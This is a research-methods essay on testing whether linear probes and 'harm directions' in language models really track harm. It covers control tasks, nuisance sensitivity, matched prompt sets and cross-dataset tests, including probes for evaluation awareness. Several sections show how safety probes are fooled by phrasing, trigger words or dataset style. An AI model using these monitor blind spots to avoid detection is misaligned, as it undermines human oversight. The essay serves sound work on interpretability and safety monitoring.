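Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) measured this effect in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*. They took questions on 16 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and labeled each question by a meaningless split of the subjects into two alphabetical groups of eight. When every subject appeared in both training and test data, a probe on one model predicted the label with a macro-F1 of 0.802, where guessing gives about 0.5. When they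 tested the probe on subjects left out of training, the score fell to 0.574, not significantly better than chance.

They therefore compared their real labels, which marked each subject as oriented towards knowledge or reasoning, with all 12,870 ways of splitting the 16 subjects into two groups of eight, refitting the probe each time. The same test would suit a harm dataset with eight harmful and eight harmless topics. The probe would have to score higher on the harm label than on nearly all the arbitrary splits.

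Another control shuffles the real labels within each topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version of this control for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position and subtracts the control probe's AUROC from the real probe's. The average difference was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so the probes detect more than position.

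A control probe trained on harm labels shuffled within each topic can learn only how often prompts on each topic are labeled harmful. The real probe's advantage over this control, called its selectivity, measures how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts on the same topic, such as a request for a toxic gas and a safety question about the same chemicals. If every prompt on a topic has the same label, the shuffle changes nothing, so selectivity is zero and the dataset cannot show whether the probe detects harm or topic.

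### How powerful a probe should be

Selectivity tends to favour simple probes, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex. They define the goal of probing as estimating the information in Harding's first criterion, and the best probe gives the tightest lower bound on that information. They therefore see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

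Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Choosing a probe for its selectivity therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since learning a language depends on memory.

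Their argument implies that a perfect probe for harm would measure how well the text determines harm, and would give the same answer for any model that preserved the text. If every sentence produces different activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so the two contain exactly the same information. In their experiments, the language model BERT carried more measurable information about parts of speech than fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, in only five of 11 languages.

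Pimentel and colleagues accept that people who prefer simple probes may care about how easily information can be extracted, but they leave that idea undefined. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure it. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. A good probe lets the sender transmit the labels cheaply, but the receiver needs the probe too:

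description length = bits to describe the probe + bits to encode the labels using its predictions

Encoding a label takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to that label. In one version of the measure, the online code, the sender transmits a first block of labels uncompressed. The sender and receiver both fit the same probe to that block, so the sender can use it to encode the next block without transmitting the probe itself.

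Sending the labels for 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, takes 1,000 bits without a probe, or one bit per label. Suppose the sender transmits the first 100 labels this way, and a probe fitted to them assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label for each remaining prompt. The other 900 labels then take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If the labels were arbitrary and the probe assigned the correct ones a probability of only 0.6, the total would be about 763 bits. A larger probe might eventually reach the same accuracy on both sets of labels, but the arbitrary set would still have taken more bits to send.

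Voita and Titov found this pattern in ELMo. At the embedding layer, before the model takes context into account, their probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%). The online code was still longer for the control labels, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. At the next layer, the lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Across ten probe designs at the embedding layer, accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly in eight cases and description length in none.

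*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that part of the dispute is only apparent. Hewitt and Liang's control randomises the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues' control changes the representation. The paper shows that randomised versions of the two controls are equivalent for choosing a probe.

The linear probe is the right one to report for a harm direction, because the claim is about the form of the information, and a large network's success would not show that any single direction carries it. Pimentel and colleagues' argument still matters when a linear probe fails, because it can miss information that a larger probe would find. Description length is most useful when two probes both score close to 100%, since it can show that one needed far fewer examples.

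### Untrained networks and surface text

Networks with random weights make a surprisingly strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network, and a linear probe on its output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. The untrained network had not learned to use context, but its output preserved information about which word was present, and most words are usually used as only one part of speech. The two networks differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained one and 31.4 for the trained one.

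As a control, a researcher can fit the harm direction again on a copy of the model with random weights. If harmful prompts contain words like "bomb", the copy's activations will carry traces of those words. An AUROC of 0.95 on the copy and 0.97 on the real model would mean that training accounts for little of the score. The researcher should also say which parts of the copy are random, because Hewitt and Liang, like Voita and Titov, kept ELMo's trained word embeddings in their untrained network.

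The other baseline is a classifier trained on the text alone, without the model's activations. It usually counts words or short strings of characters and gives more weight to rare ones. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a perfect classifier with access to the full text would match any probe. This baseline is therefore informative only because it is crude. If word counts do as well as activations, the probe's score is not evidence that the model has computed anything beyond vocabulary.

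Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad compared text with activations by reducing each to 64 features and fitting the same classifier to both. Text alone scored 0.755 on their knowledge and reasoning labels, and the activations of five models scored between 0.773 and 0.825. None of the differences was significant, but the method might have missed a real one. They planted an artificial signal of four standard deviations in the activations ten times, and the full procedure never detected it.

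The baseline matters most when the two classes come from different sources. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a model saw a text during training. One such probe had an AUROC of 0.698 when the seen and unseen texts dated from different periods. It scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on test data, where both groups of texts came from one dataset. Braun therefore requires a random-label control and the strongest available text classifier, and rejects comparisons between texts from different websites. Chua and colleagues' comparison of AdvBench with UltraChat would fail this last requirement.

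Matched pairs of prompts avoid that problem but can make the task too easy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) probed six models for four demographic attributes, using pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". All 24 combinations had an AUROC of 1.000, although the distance between the two groups of activations ranged from about 8 to 40 standard deviations. AUROC is already almost perfect at about 4 standard deviations, so it could not rank the models. It showed only that their activations reflected the word that differed. A perfect score on pairs such as "how to poison a rat" and "how to poison a rival" would have the same limitation.

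### When the free choice is the contrast prompts

Researchers compute many harm directions as a difference of means and apply them to new prompts without further training. Such a direction has little capacity to memorise, so limiting the probe's size does not help. Researchers still choose which prompts to contrast, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tests how much that choice matters.

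Evaluation awareness means that a model detects when someone is testing it. To measure it, researchers subtract the average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. They then check how well the resulting direction separates other prompts, and compare the scores between models. The method doesn't specify how to word the announcement.

Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment, and combined them into 36 pairs. He used the same task text in every framing, so only the framing could change the direction. He applied each direction to 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment, and recorded the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. A score of 0.2 therefore means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

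These are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models, by billions of parameters, for three pairs that share one evaluation framing, a notice that human supervisors are watching a trial:

| Deployment framing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request to a production system | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
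| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that larger models are more aware of evaluation if they used only the first framing, and the opposite if they used only the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation was positive in 21 and negative in 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both of their correlations fall within this range.

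A correlation over four models could easily be noise, so Noël recomputed each pair's trend on separate halves of the test prompts. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.874 after a correction for the smaller samples, so the trend depends much more on the framing than on the choice of test prompts. Trends also went in both directions in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

The directions also differed. Noël compared them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect for directions that separate true statements from false ones. Adding a control template to the prompts changed the direction considerably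 in most layers, though an instruction to judge the statement's truth changed it more.

Noël then divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of it. Much more came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that different framings ranked the models differently. The reliability of a ranking based on k framings and n sets of test items is

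reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mf/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn))

where V_m is the variance between models, V_mf and V_mi are the variances from models responding differently to framings and to items, and V_r is the remainder. With one framing and one set of items, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited framings to 0.541. The exact figures are specific to these four models: the model's share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2.

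Noël also measured what a direction would score if it carried no information about evaluation. He used a published set of 204 questions, each in two versions, from which another researcher had computed a direction by averaging the differences in activation, a_i − b_i. His control reverses a random selection of those differences:

d = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i), where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random

This control keeps the prompts and the method but removes any consistent link between the versions and evaluation. Across four models and two prompt formats, the content-free directions scored 70% to 116% as high as the published directions. For the largest model, the published score of 0.190 was below the control's average in both formats.

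The scoring rule is part of the explanation. It takes the best layer and ignores the sign, which gives any direction many chances to score well. The test prompts also contribute, because those labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions and those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993.

### What carries over to harm

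Noël repeated the word-count and content-free controls on a set of harmful and harmless instructions from a 2024 study of refusal. Word counts again gave an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave 0.799, compared with 0.595 for the evaluation prompts. He reports the content-free results for both concepts together, and the real direction beat the control by at least two standard deviations in only three of 11 combinations of model and concept.

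This result shows that separating the harmful and harmless instructions is weak evidence that a direction represents harm, because directions with no connection to harm can also do it fairly well. It doesn't show that harm directions are unrelated to harm. The real direction's AUROC on these instructions was close to 1, so it had little room to score higher than the content-free directions. If those averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.06, even a perfect direction would be less than two standard deviations ahead.

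Noël did not cross different framings for harm, so his correlations and his 0.8% are not direct evidence about harm. But researchers build harm directions in the same way, and the method gives no reason to contrast AdvBench with UltraChat rather than another pair of collections. They can compute the direction from several contrasts, compare the results by cosine similarity, and report every score beside that of a content-free direction.

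Harm probes may also need more prompts per contrast than Noël used. His task texts were identical across framings, so a single text gave almost the same direction as the full set (cosine 0.9925). On a published set of evaluation prompts with more varied wording, the cosine was 0.138. Harmful and harmless requests necessarily differ in content, so for harm probes the sample of prompts probably matters as well as the choice of datasets.

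### How a selective probe can read the wrong property

Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the activations encode the target property. This is true only if no other property predicts the labels equally well.

Suppose again that danger and bluntness always go together in a dataset, and that all 40 topics include both dangerous and harmless requests. A probe that detects only bluntness might score 97% on the harm labels and 55% on random topic labels, for a selectivity of 42 points. It would also beat a control probe trained on labels shuffled within topics. A probe on an untrained network might do badly, because recognising a blunt tone takes some knowledge of language. A probe on word counts might also do badly, because people can be blunt in many different words. Bluntness could be easy to learn from a few examples, which would make the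 description length short. The direction could also score far above its content-free version.

A probe that reads danger could produce the same results as one that reads bluntness. The controls change the labels, the network, the classifier's input or the direction, but they all use the same prompts. To tell the two probes apart, a researcher needs prompts that are blunt but harmless or dangerous but not blunt, such as a blunt request for a bread recipe and a chatty request for a poison.

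## Testing for properties that usually accompany harm

Telling such probes apart requires prompts that separate danger from bluntness, but a high AUROC on those prompts is not enough. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with two invented scores. Let T be 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a safe one, and let N be 1 for a blunt request and 0 for a chatty one. N is a nuisance, a property that is distinct from the target but may correlate with it. One score equals T and the other equals T + 0.5N.

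| Request | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty, for a bread recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt, for a bread recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chatty, for a poison | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt, for a poison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Every dangerous request gets at least 1 on both scores and every safe request gets at most 0.5, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. Rewording a chatty request to make it blunt raises only the second score. Someone who used that score to measure danger would conclude that the blunt request for a poison was more dangerous than the chatty one.

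The evidence missing here is what psychologists who design tests call discriminant validation, which checks that a measure doesn't respond to something other than its target. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske distinguished it from convergent validation, which checks that a measure does respond to its target. For example, pupils who read well may also get better marks in an arithmetic test, because the two abilities often go together. But among pupils who are equally good at arithmetic, marks should not depend on reading. Similarly, a harm score may correlate with bluntness across all prompts, but it should not depend on bluntness among prompts that are equally harmful.

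### Three measures of nuisance sensitivity

Klein turns this requirement into three measures:

- **Leak** is how well the score predicts the nuisance when the target is held fixed. It is the distance between 0.5 and the AUROC for N, averaged over the inputs with T = 0 and those with T = 1.
- **Conflict** is the AUROC for T on only those inputs where T and N disagree, such as blunt requests for bread and chatty requests for poison.
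- **CF_N** (CF stands for counterfactual) is the average change in the score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the average gap between the two target classes. It is positive when the score moves towards the target class that the nuisance accompanied in training.

A third invented score, T + 1.5N, shows how they differ. Suppose 90% of the dangerous requests in the test data are blunt and 90% of the safe ones are chatty.

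| Score | AUROC | Leak | Conflict | CF_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T + 1.5N | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The third score is higher for a blunt request for bread (1.5) than for a chatty request for poison (1). Its AUROC is still 0.99 because only one in a hundred pairs of a dangerous and a safe request consists of a chatty dangerous request and a blunt safe one. Conflict is computed only on such pairs, so it falls to 0. Leak depends on how a score orders the requests, not on the size of the values, so it is the same for the last two scores, and only CF_N distinguishes all three.

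Leak and Conflict can also be misleading. If blunt dangerous requests tend to be worse than other dangerous requests, a graded score that measured only danger would still have some Leak. The score −N would have perfect Conflict, even though it measures chattiness rather than danger. Editing a prompt avoids the problem with Leak, as long as the edit changes the wording without changing the danger.

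### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein applied these measures to two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four combinations of target and nuisance. In each he fitted 70 probes of common kinds, including differences of means and logistic regressions, at seven depths of the model. He sampled the training data so that the nuisance matched the target in 90% of examples. This is close to the natural rate in one of his datasets, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

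The restaurant reviews came from a dataset in which crowd workers had rewritten reviews to change one opinion, such as the verdict on the food. A language model edited the other texts. For example, it swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography, or removed a negation by changing "doesn't work" to "fails".

To filter out bad edits, Klein had two language models compare each original with its edited version, without telling them which was which or what should have changed, and kept only the edits that both accepted. On the restaurant reviews, 94% of the accepted edits were correct according to human labels, compared with 83% of all the edits the models judged. The filter also discarded half of the correct edits. Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how far a score moves when the text changes but neither property does. Scores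 typically moved by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between classes.

The table gives the range of CF_N among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, to within 0.01.

| Text | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
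| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

Rewriting only what a review says about the food moves the "service" score most of the way from one class to the other (0.83). In the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent in accuracy to the best one, but the most sensitive of these responded to gender more than four times as strongly as the least sensitive. Choosing among them by accuracy would in effect be choosing at random.

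Accuracy did not predict which probes were more sensitive. The rank correlation between AUROC and CF_N ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting. Testing whether the score responds to its target did not identify the more sensitive probes either. When edits reversed the opinion of the service, the service score of every near-best probe moved as it should, by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between classes, but the same probes' sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

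### Where the sensitivity comes from

A probe could depend on a nuisance property because that property usually accompanies the target in ordinary language, or because the training data happened to pair them. The product reviews can separate these explanations because negation is naturally more common in negative reviews, while writers refer to themselves about equally often in both kinds (66% and 68%). When Klein made each nuisance equally predictive in training, the typical probe became more sensitive to the first person (0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). The training data therefore created a dependence on the first person even though it is not naturally tied to sentiment.

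Balancing the training data removed most of this effect. When the nuisance matched the target only half the time, CF_N stayed within 0.08 of zero for the near-best probes on biographies and product reviews. It reached 0.28 on restaurant reviews, where the directions for service and food overlap (cosine 0.65 to 0.83), so moving an activation along one also moves it along the other. Averages can hide some of this movement. For Qwen's restaurant probes, edits raised the score in some reviews and lowered it in others, so the typical net shift was 0.07 but the typical absolute shift was 0.25.

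Someone who cannot balance the data can try to erase the nuisance from the activations. Klein computed how the average activation differed between the two values of the nuisance within each target class, removed those directions, and fitted a logistic regression to what was left. Sensitivity to gender in Qwen's biographies fell from 0.22 to 0.07 with almost no change in AUROC. Sensitivity to food fell from 0.83 to 0.34, so erasure only partly solves the problem. Choosing probes by Conflict instead of AUROC also helped. When the candidates included probes trained after erasure, choosing by Conflict lowered CF_N in every setting, by 0.04 to 0.34, and reduced AUROC by at most 0.007 on average.

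Harm was not one of the four main targets, but an appendix reports a related test on toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance property. After training on data in which the two were correlated, the most accurate probes more often than not ranked harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. The test of edits was weaker here because both judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. Replacing one group with another often changed what the comment claimed.

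A similar failure affects probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers usually fit these probes to exam-style test questions and casual user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote real user requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 94.5% of these requests as tests, but labelled none of the casually worded test prompts as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the tone.

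Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The error rate on the reformatted requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe correctly classified every casual test prompt. This agrees with Klein's result on balanced data, but it is weaker evidence that the probe detects testing. The casual test prompts were all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, which also supplied training examples, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset.

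### A matched set for harm

The same method can test a harm direction once a researcher has listed what else differs between the harmful and harmless prompts. Collections of harmful prompts often consist of commands ("Write a tutorial on ..."), contain alarming words such as "bomb", and stick to a few topics. Noël's length-only comparison showed that length matters too. Prompts from different sources also differ in style, such as spelling and politeness. Even the final token can matter. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variance in a harm direction's readings in 71 of 75 pretraining runs. Of the instructions used to compute the direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

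A matched set starts with two prompts that differ in harm and as little else as possible, then changes one other property at a time in both. In the set below, "my" makes the request harmless and "her" makes it a request to spy on someone, though neither version looks alarming.

| What changes | The two prompts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How do I read my/her texts without the passcode |
| Phrasing | Tell me how to read my/her texts without the passcode |
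| Trigger word | How do I hack into my/her texts without the passcode |
| Topic | How do I open my/her locker without the passcode |
| Length | I have one more question for you today. How do I read my/her texts without the passcode |
| Style | hey quick q, how do i read my/her texts w/o the passcode |
| Final token | How do I read my/her texts without the passcode? |
| Placebo | How can I view my/her texts without the passcode |

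Most rows omit the final punctuation so that changing the phrasing does not also change the last token. Comparing the two prompts within a row measures the response to harm, and comparing a row with the top row measures the response to a nuisance.

Suppose a direction scores the first two prompts 1 and 3, and the two commands 2.5 and 4.5. The gap due to harm is 2 and the shift due to phrasing is 1.5, so the sensitivity to phrasing is 1.5/2 = 0.75. If the placebo moves both scores by 0.1, its sensitivity is 0.05, so random variation in wording does not explain the 0.75. The direction still ranks both harmful prompts (3 and 4.5) above both harmless ones (1 and 2.5), so the AUROC is 1 and does not reveal the sensitivity to phrasing.

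One set is not enough, because a probe that detected the word "her" would pass every row. The researcher also needs sets in which "her" appears in the harmless prompt. For example, "How do I secretly move Gran's savings into my account" describes a theft, but changing "my" to "her" makes it a kind surprise.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a large dataset on this principle. They took harmful requests from 31 public collections and had the language model Claude rewrite each one as a real person might type it, then write a harmless version that kept as many of the same words as possible. A question about printing passable twenty-pound notes became harmless when "stage money" replaced "twenty pound". When a word kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, they had later pairs use it in the other kind. They did this because in many public safety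 datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone, and probes come close to a perfect score with only 32 labelled examples.

Wu and Wei's pairs hold the nuisances constant. A matched set also varies them, which their method could easily do for some nuisances. They placed both requests in a pair inside the same jailbreak template, a text that pushes a model to comply, and used 257 such templates along with four encodings. Comparing the same request across templates would show how much the template alone changes the score.

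For harm, the hardest part is changing the nuisance property without changing the harm itself. The owner of "her" texts might be a mother who has died, whose family might have good reasons to want them, so someone has to check the labels. Topic is even harder to change separately, because switching from bread to nerve gas changes the danger as well as the subject, much as replacing one group with another changed the toxicity of comments in Klein's appendix. Topic edits are useful only when the possible injuries are about equally serious.

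### Phrasing against content

An experiment posted on an online forum varied phrasing and harmful content independently. Its author wrote 20 sets of four texts, each with a harmful command, a neutral command, and a statement matching each command. In one set, the commands are to write a tutorial on making a bomb and a tutorial on making a candle, and the statements describe what bombs and candles are and how people can make them. The author scored all 80 texts along one direction in each of nine models, with sizes from 82 million to 8 billion parameters.

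The results use partial eta squared, the share of the variance in scores that a factor explains, excluding variance due to the other factors. The average was 0.638 for phrasing and 0.083 for content. Phrasing had a significant effect in all nine models, and content in five. The neutral text scored higher than its harmful counterpart in 77% of the comparisons, the opposite of what a direction for harm should produce. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the command about candles scored 0.957 and the one about bombs scored 0.944. The author concluded that the direction tracks grammar and suggested that models may not encode harmfulness linearly at all.

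The evidence for the claim about grammar is fairly strong. Turning a statement into a command raised the score by about as much for candles as for bombs, with an interaction between phrasing and content of only 0.002. If the score had risen because a command about bombs is a harmful request and a statement about bombs is not, the increase would have been much larger for bombs.

However, the author computed this direction from 15 pairs of phrases that a model might use to refuse or comply, such as "I can't" and "Of course". Neither phrase describes anything harmful. A direction computed this way could depend heavily on grammar even if a more usual harm direction, fitted to harmful and harmless requests, did not. The experiment shows that refusal phrases are a poor basis for measuring harm, and the same 80 texts would be a good test of directions fitted to prompts.

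A property can explain very little of the variance and still be easy to read along some direction, so a small share of the variance doesn't show that harm is nonlinear either. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 10 for a command and 0 for a statement, and the second is 1 for harmful text and 0 for neutral text. With equal numbers of each kind, phrasing accounts for 99% of the total variance, but a probe that reads only the second entry still separates harmful from neutral text perfectly.

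The author anticipated part of this objection and computed another direction from the differences between harmful and neutral commands. Since both prompts in each pair are commands, their difference should contain little about phrasing. But content had an effect of only 0.006 along this direction, compared with 0.613 for phrasing.

The method may have caused that result. The direction was the first principal component of the 20 differences, the line along which they vary most. Suppose two of the differences are (1, 5) and (1, −5), where the first entry represents harm and the second something specific to each pair. Principal component analysis normally first subtracts the average difference, which here is (1, 0), the part the pairs share. It then returns the direction of the second entry. One harmful text scores above its neutral twin along that direction and the other scores below, so the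 average effect of content is zero. A difference of means would have kept the shared part and returned the direction of the first entry.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Tsatsos fitted linear probes to XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For example, a safe prompt about killing a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on a kind of prompt that was absent from its training data, together with the unsafe counterparts. The probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

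Linear probes can therefore detect something related to harm beyond the presence of trigger words, but they also respond to how alarming a prompt sounds. Tsatsos applied the same probes to 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts, at most 3% of ordinary instructions, and 59% to 81% of the benchmark's toxic prompts. Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong, but a few errors could not explain so large a gap between ordinary instructions and safe prompts that sound alarming. How alarming a prompt sounds therefore belongs on the list of nuisances, even for a probe that has learned to distinguish killing a process from killing a person.

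### Nuisances that nobody has listed

A matched set tests only the nuisances its writer thought of. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, offer a way to look for others. They worked with ResNet50, a network that classifies images, and fitted linear probes for 148 kinds of object. For each kind, such as horses, they carried out three steps:

1. Fit a probe to images with and without horses.
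2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect the ones it wrongly labels as horses.
3. Fit another probe to separate those mistakes from ordinary images without horses.

The new probe was trained without any horses. Probes trained this way detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes. The new and original directions for an object had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from properties that accompany the object, such as the grass around a horse.

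The procedure probably overstates this. The mistakes come from the original probe, so a probe fitted to them will tend to point the same way whatever the original had learned. A mistake may also resemble the object, as a cow resembles a horse. A separate test avoids both problems by replacing the background of each test image with one from an unrelated picture. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the standard probe and from 80% to 54% for the difference of means, where guessing gives 50%. Odd-looking images might account for some of the loss, but a probe trained to match the object's outline lost only about four points, from 63% to 59%.

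More training data helped the standard logistic regression probe but not the difference of means, which is also the usual way to compute a harm direction. If 99 of 100 harmful prompts are blunt, the one chatty prompt barely changes their average. Logistic regression can give such exceptions more influence because it adjusts the boundary to reduce its errors on them.

To apply the procedure to harm, a researcher would collect harmless prompts that the probe flags, such as the alarming but safe ones from OR-Bench, and fit a second probe to separate them from ordinary harmless prompts. If the second probe detected harmful prompts nearly as well as the original, the researcher could look for features that the flagged prompts share and write edits to test each feature. The result would need more caution than in the case of horses because harm, unlike the presence of a horse in a picture, comes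 in degrees. A request that a benchmark labels safe can still be slightly dangerous, so a probe fitted to such requests might learn a weak version of harm itself.

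## Testing the direction on unfamiliar inputs

A matched set can break only the correlations its writer thought of, but prompts that other people collected for other purposes or in other languages may break ones the writer missed.

Performance on unfamiliar prompts helps show whether a direction represents the model's concept of harm, because a concept should apply to new cases. Someone with the concept of harm can apply it to a swindle or a poison they have never heard of. Similarly, the direction should still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones when the topic, source and wording change. A probe that detects bluntness would fail on a forum where everyone is polite, because harmful and harmless posts would have the same tone.

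### What is new in the test

Papers use "held-out" for tests of very different difficulty.

| What is new | What may stay the same as in training |
|---|---|
| Rows | The requests themselves, if the dataset repeats them |
| Content | The source, with its style, format and range of topics |
| Dataset | Habits that benchmark writers share, such as commands and alarming words |
| Language | The requests, if the test prompts are translations |
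| Kind of harm | The style and format of the collection |

Holding out rows is the weakest test. If a dataset contains the same request in several wrappers, a random split puts copies in both the training and test sets, so the probe can succeed by recognising the request. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in their early experiments. Their follow-up had only 700 different requests in 1,000 rows per model, so they kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split.

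### Accurate probes that missed new harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested harm probes on new datasets. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. When the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless, accuracy was above 98%.

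They then trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other datasets. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes labelled correctly for three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
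| Gemma-3-27b | BeaverTailsEval | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Across all seven models, the probes' accuracy was between 0% and 43% on the harmful sets and between 79% and 95% on the harmless one. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, including most of the harmful ones.

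To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%, so the probes' high scores could also have come from vocabulary.

Next, they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless and wrongly flagged the other 63% to 92%. In one sentence, the researchers predict that a probe that understood harm would do badly here, which would be true only if the correct label were still "harmful", but they later treat "harmless" as the right answer.

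When GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on instructional phrasing. The cleaned prompts support this well, but the paraphrases are weaker evidence. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless anyway, so they might have done the same for any prompt worded unlike the harmful training set. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would have tested this, but the experiment paraphrased only harmless ones.

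The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. Changing the method did not help much. Probes on the first and middle layers and probes on models without safety training also did badly on new datasets. Logistic regression and a small neural network were only about 23% to 30% accurate on cleaned prompts.

### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

These results are strong evidence against calling those probes detectors of harm, but much weaker evidence about what the models represent. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so the probes could separate them without using information about harm, even if the activations contained it.

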